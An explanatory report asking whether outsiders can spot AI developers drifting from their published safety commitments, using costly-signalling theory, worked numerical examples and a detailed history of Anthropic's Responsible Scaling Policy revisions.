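# Can an AI developer's drift from its safety commitments be detected before harm occurs?

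## What do AI developers promise about safety, and what counts as drifting from it?

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known Western developers, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are among their Chinese rivals. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through vast numbers of computer chips, which produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish them for anyone to download. Both kinds of company soon start on the next model, which usually costs more than the last, so they compete for customers, investors and scarce researchers.

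AI developers warn that their own products could become dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that they most often mention help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The companies have promised to look for these dangers, guard against them and, if necessary, hold a model back. Anyone who relies on those promises needs a way to tell, before people get hurt, that a company has started to take its commitments less seriously.

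### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Both share a core idea that a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, calls an "if-then commitment". If a model has ability X, then safeguard Y must be in place, and the company will delay release, or even development, until it is.

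In a slightly simplified version of the primer's example, the framework requires action once a model can advise a novice well enough to give the novice a real chance of making and using a chemical or biological weapon. That level of ability is the threshold. Once a model reaches it, the company may release the model only in a form from which a determined user cannot extract the advice. The company must also store the weights where a terrorist group could not steal them, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the model's trained refusals. If the company cannot do both, it must delay the release.

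It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Ideally, testers would give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and a search engine, then see who managed to make a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. When the primer was written, companies mostly used much easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Developers can therefore leave a buffer and act when a model seems close. Even a failure is weak evidence if the testers didn't try hard to get the model's best performance.

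A framework leaves a lot to judgement. Someone has to choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model, set the size of the buffer and judge when a safeguard is good enough. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, requires the company to withhold a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A company can become laxer in any of these decisions without changing its written policy.

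The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that competing companies might sign up to such a commitment partly because nobody has to agree on when the danger will arrive. People who expect it soon get safeguards soon, while sceptics can expect the commitment to require little of them beyond the testing.

### From a White House pledge to state law

AI developers have built up their safety promises in stages since 2023. In July of that year, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), preserved in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, contains eight promises, including testing models before release, partly with independent experts, and protecting unreleased weights against theft. It sets no thresholds, and no company promised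 to stop if a test went badly.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk, in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

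*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study that collected every public version of the companies' safety frameworks it could trace, counts twelve companies that have published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR had counted the same twelve nine months earlier, so the number has not changed even though companies have rewritten their frameworks. Some frameworks are more complete than others. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Several companies, including Anthropic, have published new versions since then.

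Twelve is also well short of the twenty that signed. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had no framework as of late 2025. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By July 2026 Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name) still had none, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The count slightly understates Chinese activity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a separate set of Chinese industry commitments, worded much like Seoul's, on testing for severe threats and openness about what models can do.

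The law is the newest source of safety commitments. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that develop models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks its signatories for a framework. Because SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, a developer that ignores its own may now be breaking the law, although it still writes the framework and can rewrite it.

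### Drift, breach and revision

In public debate, people often confuse three things that can happen to a promise. The example of an invented company, Larkfield, will help distinguish them.

A breach is conduct that contradicts a promise still in force. In its framework, Larkfield promises that outside experts will finish testing every new model for weapons knowledge before release. After a rival announces a launch, Larkfield releases its own model with the experts only halfway through their tests. To establish the breach, an outsider needs only the text of the promise, the release date and the date the testing finished.

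A revision is a change to the promise itself. Larkfield used to promise a full round of tests every six months. Its models now improve too fast for a fixed schedule to make sense, so it promises a full round after every significant jump in ability instead, and explains the change.

Drift is a lasting fall in the weight a developer gives to safety compared with what it promised, whether or not it formally breaks a promise. Larkfield has always promised "thorough" testing before release. Two years ago, its testers had eight weeks and twice persuaded management to postpone a launch. Now they have nine days, and management sets the launch date before they start. Larkfield still tests every model and has not edited its framework, but it has drifted because safety counts for less in its decisions than it did.

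That last case is drift without a breach. The switch away from the six-month calendar is a revision but not drift, since Larkfield may well test more often than before. A breach can also occur without drift, as when a company misses a reporting deadline through a clerical mistake, admits it and fixes the procedure.

"Weight" in the definition means how much time, money or competitive position the company will give up for safety. Outsiders can only infer this from the company's choices. "Lasting" excludes a single rushed launch. Because if-then commitments call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, a company can drift without cutting its safety work. The same safety team with the same budget may be less than the company promised once its models are far more capable.

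Because drift is measured against a company's own promises, a company that promised very little can hardly drift. This applies to DeepSeek, which has no published framework, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's models are safe. Drift measures how reliably a company keeps its promises, so an outsider who wants to know which company is most dangerous needs other evidence as well.

It also matters whether the company made a promise at all. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked AI companies' commitments, urged them to explain their plans for various situations and to keep those explanations distinct from binding commitments. Dropping a plan is weaker evidence of drift than dropping a commitment. The site also recommended conditional commitments for precautions that are burdensome and do little good unless every company takes them. A company would promise to act once it has assurance that its rivals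 will, so it wouldn't break the promise by not acting if that assurance never came.

A company can change its framework without betraying its commitments. The Seoul text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies' approaches to "evolve", provided that they give their reasons in public. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for updating. Zhu, who studies changes that companies fail to point out, declines to infer intent from them, because the people who write the announcements may simply be more interested in what is new. Still, revision would be the tidiest way for a company to get out of a promise it no longer wants to keep. The changed text alone will rarely show whether a company revised its framework for that reason.

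### What a company would do anyway

Much safety work can be explained without any special concern about catastrophe. This report uses "ordinary commercial behaviour" to mean whatever a competent firm without that concern would do anyway, including the safety work that customers, insurers or courts demand. A bank will not buy a model that leaks its clients' records. An insurer may ask for evidence of testing before it writes a policy. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, part of what the Future of Life Institute describes as a growing wave of wrongful-death claims. A competent firm would respond by changing how its chatbot handles conversations about suicide. Securing a model's weights keeps them from terrorists and also from competitors, who could otherwise use an expensive model without paying to develop it.

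All of this can make people safer, but it is weak evidence of the company's priorities, because a company with quite different priorities would have done it too. Better evidence comes from acts that ordinary commercial motives do not easily explain, such as keeping a finished, saleable model off the market for months because of worrying test results.

The baseline also changes over time, and publishing a safety framework is now weaker evidence of unusual concern than it was three years ago. When the first framework appeared in September 2023, no law required one, and publishing it set a company apart. Today a large developer in California has to publish one, and the Future of Life Institute observed companies issuing fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

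### Why not simply wait for harm?

The most obvious test of a company's safety is its accident record, which is a decent test for common harms. If a developer's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice every week, outsiders will soon be able to count the incidents and compare its record with those of its rivals.

The frameworks, though, mostly concern rare and enormous harms, so a record without catastrophes is weak evidence that a company hasn't drifted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a company that has drifted has a 3 percent chance. The careful company would have about a 95 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and the drifting company about an 86 percent chance. An observer who initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that a company had drifted would still put it at about 47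 percent after five years without a catastrophe.

By the time the record becomes informative, it may be too late to act on it. A developer cannot recall stolen model weights or make people forget how to build a weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, recommends a prompt response to frequent, fast-spreading harms. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

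The alternative to counting harms is to watch leading indicators, which change before harm occurs. At a chemical plant, the injury count is a lagging indicator, while the number of skipped safety inspections is a leading one and can double in a year when nobody is hurt. But a leading indicator can be wrong, since the skipped inspections may have been useless. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. California's governor raised both concerns when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024. In the passage quoted in a California Assembly analysis, he rejected the idea of waiting for disaster before protecting the public, but he also rejected the bill because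 it lacked a basis in "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Candidates for leading indicators of drift have to come from what a company does before any model causes damage, and outsiders have to be able to see them. Four kinds of evidence meet both conditions:

- Policies, meaning the safety frameworks and the edits that companies make to them.
- Releases, including how long a company tests a model, what it publishes about the results, and whether it ever holds a model back.
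- Staffing, above all who leaves the safety teams, what they say on the way out, and what becomes of the teams.
- Terms of use, the rules on what customers may do with a model, together with the company's choice of which customers to serve.

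## Why can a safety measure and a business decision look the same from outside?

Even a delayed release can have an ordinary commercial explanation. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier example, finishes a model and holds it back for three months. Its managers may be worried about what the model can do. They may also be short of computer chips to run it for paying customers, or hope that a reputation for caution will win them contracts with banks. Outsiders can't tell from the launch date alone which of these reasons led to the delay.

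The economic theory of costly signalling, which began with job applicants, addresses situations like this. A costly signal is an act that shows a company's intent because a company without that intent would find it too expensive.

### Why a degree can be informative

An employer usually can't tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be excellent. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked what the employer could learn from applicants' choices, such as getting a degree. He concluded that a degree can separate good applicants from bad ones only if getting it is less of a burden for the good ones, in money, time and mental strain combined. If the burden were the same for everyone, everyone would respond to the same wage offer in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from the degree.

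Spence illustrated this with two groups of workers. Workers in the first group produce 1 and pay 1 for each unit of education, while those in the second produce 2 and pay half as much per unit. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. If "enough" means 1.5 units, a less productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is worse than the wage of 1 available without studying. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect, because everyone would study to meet a lower one and no one would study to meet a higher one.

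In this example, education doesn't make anyone more productive. It is informative only because imitation isn't worthwhile, and the workers don't even need to think of themselves as sending a signal.

The employer in Spence's model can also correct its mistakes, because it eventually finds out how productive each new worker is and adjusts its next wage offer. People who judge AI companies get much less of this feedback, since the harms that safety frameworks address are rare, so customers and governments could keep rewarding an uninformative signal for years.

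### Two firms and one delay

The same reasoning applies to an AI company deciding whether to delay a model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two firms have each finished a model with worrying test results. A delay would cost either firm 10 in lost sales and earn it a reputation for caution worth 6 in future business. One firm is purely commercial and counts nothing else. The other is careful and also values the harm a delay would avoid at 8.

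The commercial firm would lose 4 by delaying (6 − 10), so it releases the model. The careful firm would gain 4 (6 + 8 − 10), so it waits. An outsider who knows these numbers can tell the firms apart by whether they delay. Spence's condition holds because a delay costs the commercial firm 10 but costs the careful firm only 2 after subtracting the harm avoided (10 − 8).

The result depends on the numbers, though, and markets change them.

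| Situation | Cost of delay | Value of reputation | Commercial firm's gain from delay | Careful firm's gain from delay | Who delays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | −4 | 4 | Careful firm only |
| Reputation becomes more valuable | 10 | 12 | 2 | 10 | Both |
| Computing power is short | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 | Both |
| A rival is about to launch | 15 | 6 | −9 | −1 | Neither |

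The value of reputation might double if big customers started to insist on cautious suppliers. A good reputation can also help with recruitment. Lazzaro (2024) reported that growing distrust of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping rivals such as Anthropic attract researchers. The cost of delay might fall to 4 if a company didn't have enough chips to serve the new model widely, since it would have few extra sales to lose.

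If reputation is worth 6, a delay distinguishes the two firms only when it costs between 6 and 14. The width of that range, 8, equals the value the careful firm puts on the harm avoided. A firm that cared only a little would have a much narrower range, so outsiders would struggle to distinguish it from a firm that didn't care at all.

Delay is probably expensive for leading developers most of the time. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), explained that developers recoup a significant part of a model's training cost in the first few months after release. After that, rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay uses up part of the most profitable period. A long delay to a leading model can therefore be good evidence of safety concerns if the company had no commercial reason to wait. Outsiders seldom know enough about a company's chip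 supply or order book to rule out such a reason. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in 2026, which the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes as a precaution against misuse.

### What the example implies

When reputation is worth 12, the commercial firm's delay prevents as much harm as the careful firm's. An outsider should welcome both delays but infer very little about either firm from them.

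An action is good evidence that a company cares about safety only if a company that didn't care would have more to lose by imitating it. A company may truthfully report that it spent a fortune on safety, but outsiders can learn little from the figure if a company indifferent to safety would have spent the same to keep its customers. They can learn more from some inexpensive actions. For example, a company with nothing to hide risks little by letting an outside evaluator publish findings without a company veto, while a company whose testing is a sham may risk a great deal.

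A sincere company can also stop sending a signal because its rivals have changed what it stands to lose. In the last row of the table, the careful firm releases its model although it cares about safety as much as before. Rivals can also lead it to release by making a delay less useful. If another company has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, holding back a second one prevents less harm. Suppose the careful firm now values the harm avoided at 3, only because there is less harm to avoid. Delay would leave the firm worse off by 1 (6 + 3 − 10), so it releases the model.

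A firm that had drifted might make the same choice. The amount of harm would be the same as before, but the firm would care less about it and so also arrive at a value of 3. Someone who knew only that the firm had stopped delaying its models couldn't tell these two histories apart. They would also need to know what rivals had released in the meantime and what a delay would have cost.

Drift can also stay hidden. While a reputation for caution is worth 12, a firm's concern about harm could fall from 8 to zero and the firm would still delay its models. Its release dates would look the same until that reputation lost some of its value, and by then the firm might have a far more dangerous model to release.

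### Anthropic's chatbot and OpenAI's system card

CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that studies security and new technology, applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. The paper is mostly about how governments and armed forces can reassure one another, but it also covers companies. It distinguishes four kinds of cost:

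- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be costly to break, such as a promise to test and evaluate models.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as when a developer or government builds large testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems or tools that account for how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. One example is investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

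The categories describe when a sender incurs a cost, not how informative that cost is. Reducible costs look like the weakest evidence of motive, because a purely commercial firm will also accept a cost it expects to earn back. Tying hands is only as strong a signal as the penalty for breaking the promise, so a safety framework that a company can quietly rewrite is a weak signal.

To show how companies send such signals, the paper compared two choices by leading developers. In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with its GPT-4 model. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks received it well. The paper considered it less successful as a broader sign of commitment to safety, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. ChatGPT's popularity alarmed competitors, and some tried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews.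 Google set up a "green lane" to release products faster.

Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The paper classed this as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible future revenue, and praised the company for avoiding "frantic corner-cutting".

The comparison is reasonable but less decisive than it looks, because a company's intent shows in what it expected to give up when it made the decision. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would be. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model that many of its customers were already using. Holding back a chatbot at that time may have seemed a much smaller sacrifice than it does in hindsight. Any further delay after ChatGPT took off would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's intent, as long as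 Anthropic chose to delay and wasn't simply still preparing the product. The innocent explanation for OpenAI's release is that it had little reason to expect a race, and it presumably published no comparable safety report with ChatGPT because the underlying model wasn't new.

The paper caused trouble because Helen Toner, one of its three authors, sat on OpenAI's board. Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her and that the paper was dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand AI developers' intentions. The Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* lists the quarrel among several conflicts before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived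 ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report, attributed to a single source, that Altman had pitted board members against each other to force Toner out.

In the court battle between Elon Musk and Altman, Toner testified that the board fired Altman over a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, and not over any single action (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). It would therefore be wrong to attribute the firing to the paper. Altman was back as chief executive within days. His reaction to the paper may be the most useful part of the episode for the theory of signalling. If a few pages in a think-tank paper could endanger OpenAI, a reputation for safety was already valuable to an AI company in 2023, and a purely commercial firm would have had a reason to seek one.

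### How signals wear out

Sarita Rosenstock (2023) set out a broader framework in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*. She defines beneficence signalling as all the ways AI developers can convey that their technology, and the way they build it, are likely to benefit society. This covers much more than deliberate announcements, because observers can draw conclusions from anything a company visibly does. Rosenstock asks how easy a signal is to fake, how its meaning depends on context, and how that meaning changes over time.

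Fakeability is how easily someone can send a signal without having the quality it stands for. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, and a sluggish gazelle can't easily do the same. Bright colours warn predators that a frog is poisonous, but some harmless frogs have them too. Rosenstock treats cost and fakeability as two ways of describing the same protection against imitators. It is easy to fake a statement of ethical principles but much harder to fake test results that outsiders can reproduce.

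The same signal can mean different things in different contexts. The people who draft a company's ethical principles may believe every word, but the document may be useless for predicting what the company will do, because other people with different incentives make the decisions. Companies can also mislead without writing anything false. Rosenstock's example is a developer that advertises a product's good score on one measure and omits its poor score on a related one.

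Her main example of change over time comes from university teaching. An essay used to be fairly good evidence that a student had learned the material. ChatGPT made essays almost effortless to produce, so they lost most of their value as evidence, even though they looked the same. Similarly, in the numerical example, a shortage of computing power makes delays less informative. Rewarding a signal can also make it less reliable. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, if governments and customers rewarded companies for the number of pages in their system cards, companies would write longer ones.

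Rosenstock's point about vague words is the one in the paper most relevant to drift. A grocer who sells 2 kilograms of rice as 5 will soon lose customers, but one who slightly shrinks a "bushel" may get away with it for a long time, and may do it again once buyers have adjusted. Safety frameworks contain many similarly vague terms. If a company promises "thorough" testing, the testing can become a little less thorough with each model, and no single change will be large enough to cause a scandal.

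Rosenstock recommends relying on varied signals, since a company can game a single measure more easily than many. Her framework is theoretical, and she doesn't measure how AI companies respond to particular signals. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that finding signals that work should be an urgent research programme. He calls a developer "benign" if it poses no significant danger to third parties. To judge a developer benign, outsiders would need high confidence that it won't cause or enable a catastrophe by accident, and that its statements about risks and uses are complete and accurate. They would also need to know that it isn't planning deliberate harm, and that visible signs would appear early enough for others to act if its plans changed. This last condition is close to early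 detection of drift, although drift needn't involve any wish to do harm.

Brundage gives two reasons why it is difficult for outsiders to check an AI company's claims. The same AI system can have harmless and harmful uses, and the information that would reassure outsiders may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though cars are a much narrower technology than AI. But rivals have solved comparable problems. Inspectors check chemical factories for weapons production while protecting commercial secrets, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment to find out whether they could detect underground nuclear tests. Brundage wants similar trials with AI companies, research into what information outsiders need, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims.

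He also expects credible signals to reduce corner-cutting, because a company that knows its rivals are taking precautions risks less by taking its own. In the numerical example, this would lower the cost of delay. Delays would then be weaker evidence of motive, since a commercial firm could afford them too, but they would be more common.

### What makes a sign of drift diagnostic

Spence described signals as observations that shift an employer's estimate of a worker's productivity. How far the estimate should shift depends on how common the observation is among productive workers compared with unproductive ones. Likewise, an observation is diagnostic of drift if it is much more common among drifting companies than among others.

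An action is evidence of drift only if a drifting company is more likely to take it than a company that is keeping its commitments. Larkfield cut its testing time from eight weeks to nine days. A drifting company might well do that, but so might a company whose testers had automated most of their work. The shorter test is a reason to look more closely, but it is only weak evidence of drift until someone has ruled out better tools. If the testers had instead found a serious problem and Larkfield had launched on the planned date without a fix or an explanation, that would be much stronger evidence, because companies that still give safety its promised weight would rarely do this.

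A sign that strongly indicates drift can still be rare. Most drifting companies may never do anything so blatant, or may do it where outsiders can't see it, so its absence is only weak evidence that a company isn't drifting.

### Does motive matter if the conduct is good?

A sceptic might reply that outsiders should judge conduct and ignore motive. A safeguard that stops someone from building a weapon protects potential victims equally well whether the company installed it out of conscience or to please an insurer. Rosenstock provides much of the case for this view. She argues that nobody can detect intentions directly and that the idea of intention is even less clear when applied to a company of many people. Behaviour also depends so heavily on circumstances that an observer who focuses on intent may predict it badly. She would rather adjust what society demands of companies until good behaviour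 is their most rational response.

The sceptic is right about how well people are protected today, but predicting what firms will do later is harder. When reputation is worth 12, both firms in the example delay their models, and they could build up identical records over several years. If its value then fell back to 6, the careful firm would still delay but the commercial firm would not. Someone who had looked only at their conduct would have had no reason to expect this difference. This matters for safety frameworks because they are largely promises about situations that haven't arisen yet, in which the models will be more dangerous and probably more profitable.

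"Motive" here can mean how much the company would give up to avoid harm (the 8 in the example), rather than what executives privately feel. Rosenstock herself recommends looking for signs of a "beneficent disposition" instead of evidence of intention. She draws on the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness, in which a trustworthy party is competent and treats other people's reliance on it as a compelling reason to act as they expect. Competence matters too, because a company can care a great deal about safety and be bad at it.

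Even a good estimate of motive has limited use. When a delay costs 15, both the careful firm and the commercial firm release their models. Laws can also make motive less important. With the table's starting values, a fine of 5 for releasing too early would make waiting the better choice for the commercial firm, by 1. But a regulator could impose that fine only if it could establish that a release was too early, and under California's SB 53 each developer writes the framework that would help settle that question.

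## What does a change to a written safety policy show?

Safety frameworks are the easiest of the four kinds of evidence to examine, because they are public and dated, so anyone can compare two versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good main case because it was the first such framework and Anthropic has revised it eight times. In February 2026 the company removed its best-known promise, to stop if it could not make its models safe enough.

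### The promise to pause and its exceptions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. It also included a pause commitment, a promise to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

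Anthropic's policy also contained a competitor clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if rivals went ahead without them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, trace how Anthropic widened the clause. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it applied if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, and said it would press the US government to regulate.

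The first exception might never have applied to anyone. The second applied if even one competitor was less careful, which is quite likely among a dozen or more serious developers. So the pause commitment had depended on rivals' behaviour for sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. Many readers still took it to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added in version 3.0

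Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It removes the pause language. It also removes the detailed requirements for levels of ability well beyond current models, because Anthropic now considers those requirements "overly rigid". The company no longer unilaterally promises to reach Security Level 4, the research institute RAND's standard for protecting model weights against theft by states. That standard is now one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

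Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI that automates AI research and replaced it with a much higher one. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case", a document explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In the February wording, the new threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never given a threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the new text.

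The revised policy keeps the safeguards already in use. Anthropic commits to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers (filters that block dangerous questions and answers), access controls and security measures. A designated officer still oversees the policy, employees can still report violations anonymously, and an outside party still checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures.

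There are three main additions:

- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic sets out the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and its reasons for going ahead. They also cover models that only its own staff use, if those pose significant extra risk. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, and omits important information from the public version.
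- A Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and grades its own progress.
- New commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its rivals' safety when it has strong evidence that all those at the same level can make that argument. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

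The new competitor commitments reverse the default in the old clause. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. The stricter safeguards used to stay in place when this was uncertain, but now they don't apply.

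### Five months of further edits

Anthropic has changed the policy four more times since February. This table is based on Anthropic's changelogs and on Williams and Freund's account of the competitor clause.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with a pause commitment and an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider competitor clause; full testing every six months instead of three; general testing requirements in place of some fixed methods |
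| 2.1 | March 2025 | More detailed thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
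| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold rewritten; fewer staff guaranteed the unredacted Risk Reports; redactions disclosed |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

Some of these edits strengthen oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors, demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. These powers matter only if the trust uses them, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested a review of the August 2026 report.

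Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) narrowed a different check. Anthropic had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version left out too much. The new version guarantees them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. Anthropic said it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. That is plausible, since a secret known to thousands of people is hard to keep, and 200 readers are still enough for someone to object. A company with something to hide might make the same edit, but it would probably choose a much smaller number.

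### Do strict thresholds distort reporting?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the rewrite by arguing that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold. Admitting that it had could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause, and the people making that judgment would also have faced the consequences.

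The pressure matters mainly because tests often don't give clear answers. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

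Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold. Its managers estimate the loss from wrongly denying it at 200, counting harm and lost trust. If admitting it means a pause, at a loss of 100, they will admit it only when they think a crossing is more than 50 percent likely. If admitting it means writing a report, at a loss of 10, they will admit it at anything above 5 percent. Larkfield will be franker under the reporting rule, but the dangerous model will stay in use. Whether that rule makes people safer depends on what governments, customers and rivals do after reading the report.

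Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company might not reduce the danger. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 that if one developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is strongest if rivals are close behind and would not slow down in response. It is weaker if a company has a long lead, and Anthropic recognises that exception in its new commitments. The argument also assumes that Anthropic does more good by being among the leaders than it does harm by adding competitive pressure, and outsiders can hardly measure that balance.

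Anthropic has since provided a partial test of the incentive argument. Under version 3.4, the AI research threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research probably contributed substantially to the doubling. A doubled rate means two years of normal progress in one year. If normal progress multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9 each year (3 times the computing power, used 3 times as efficiently), a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. The doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it.

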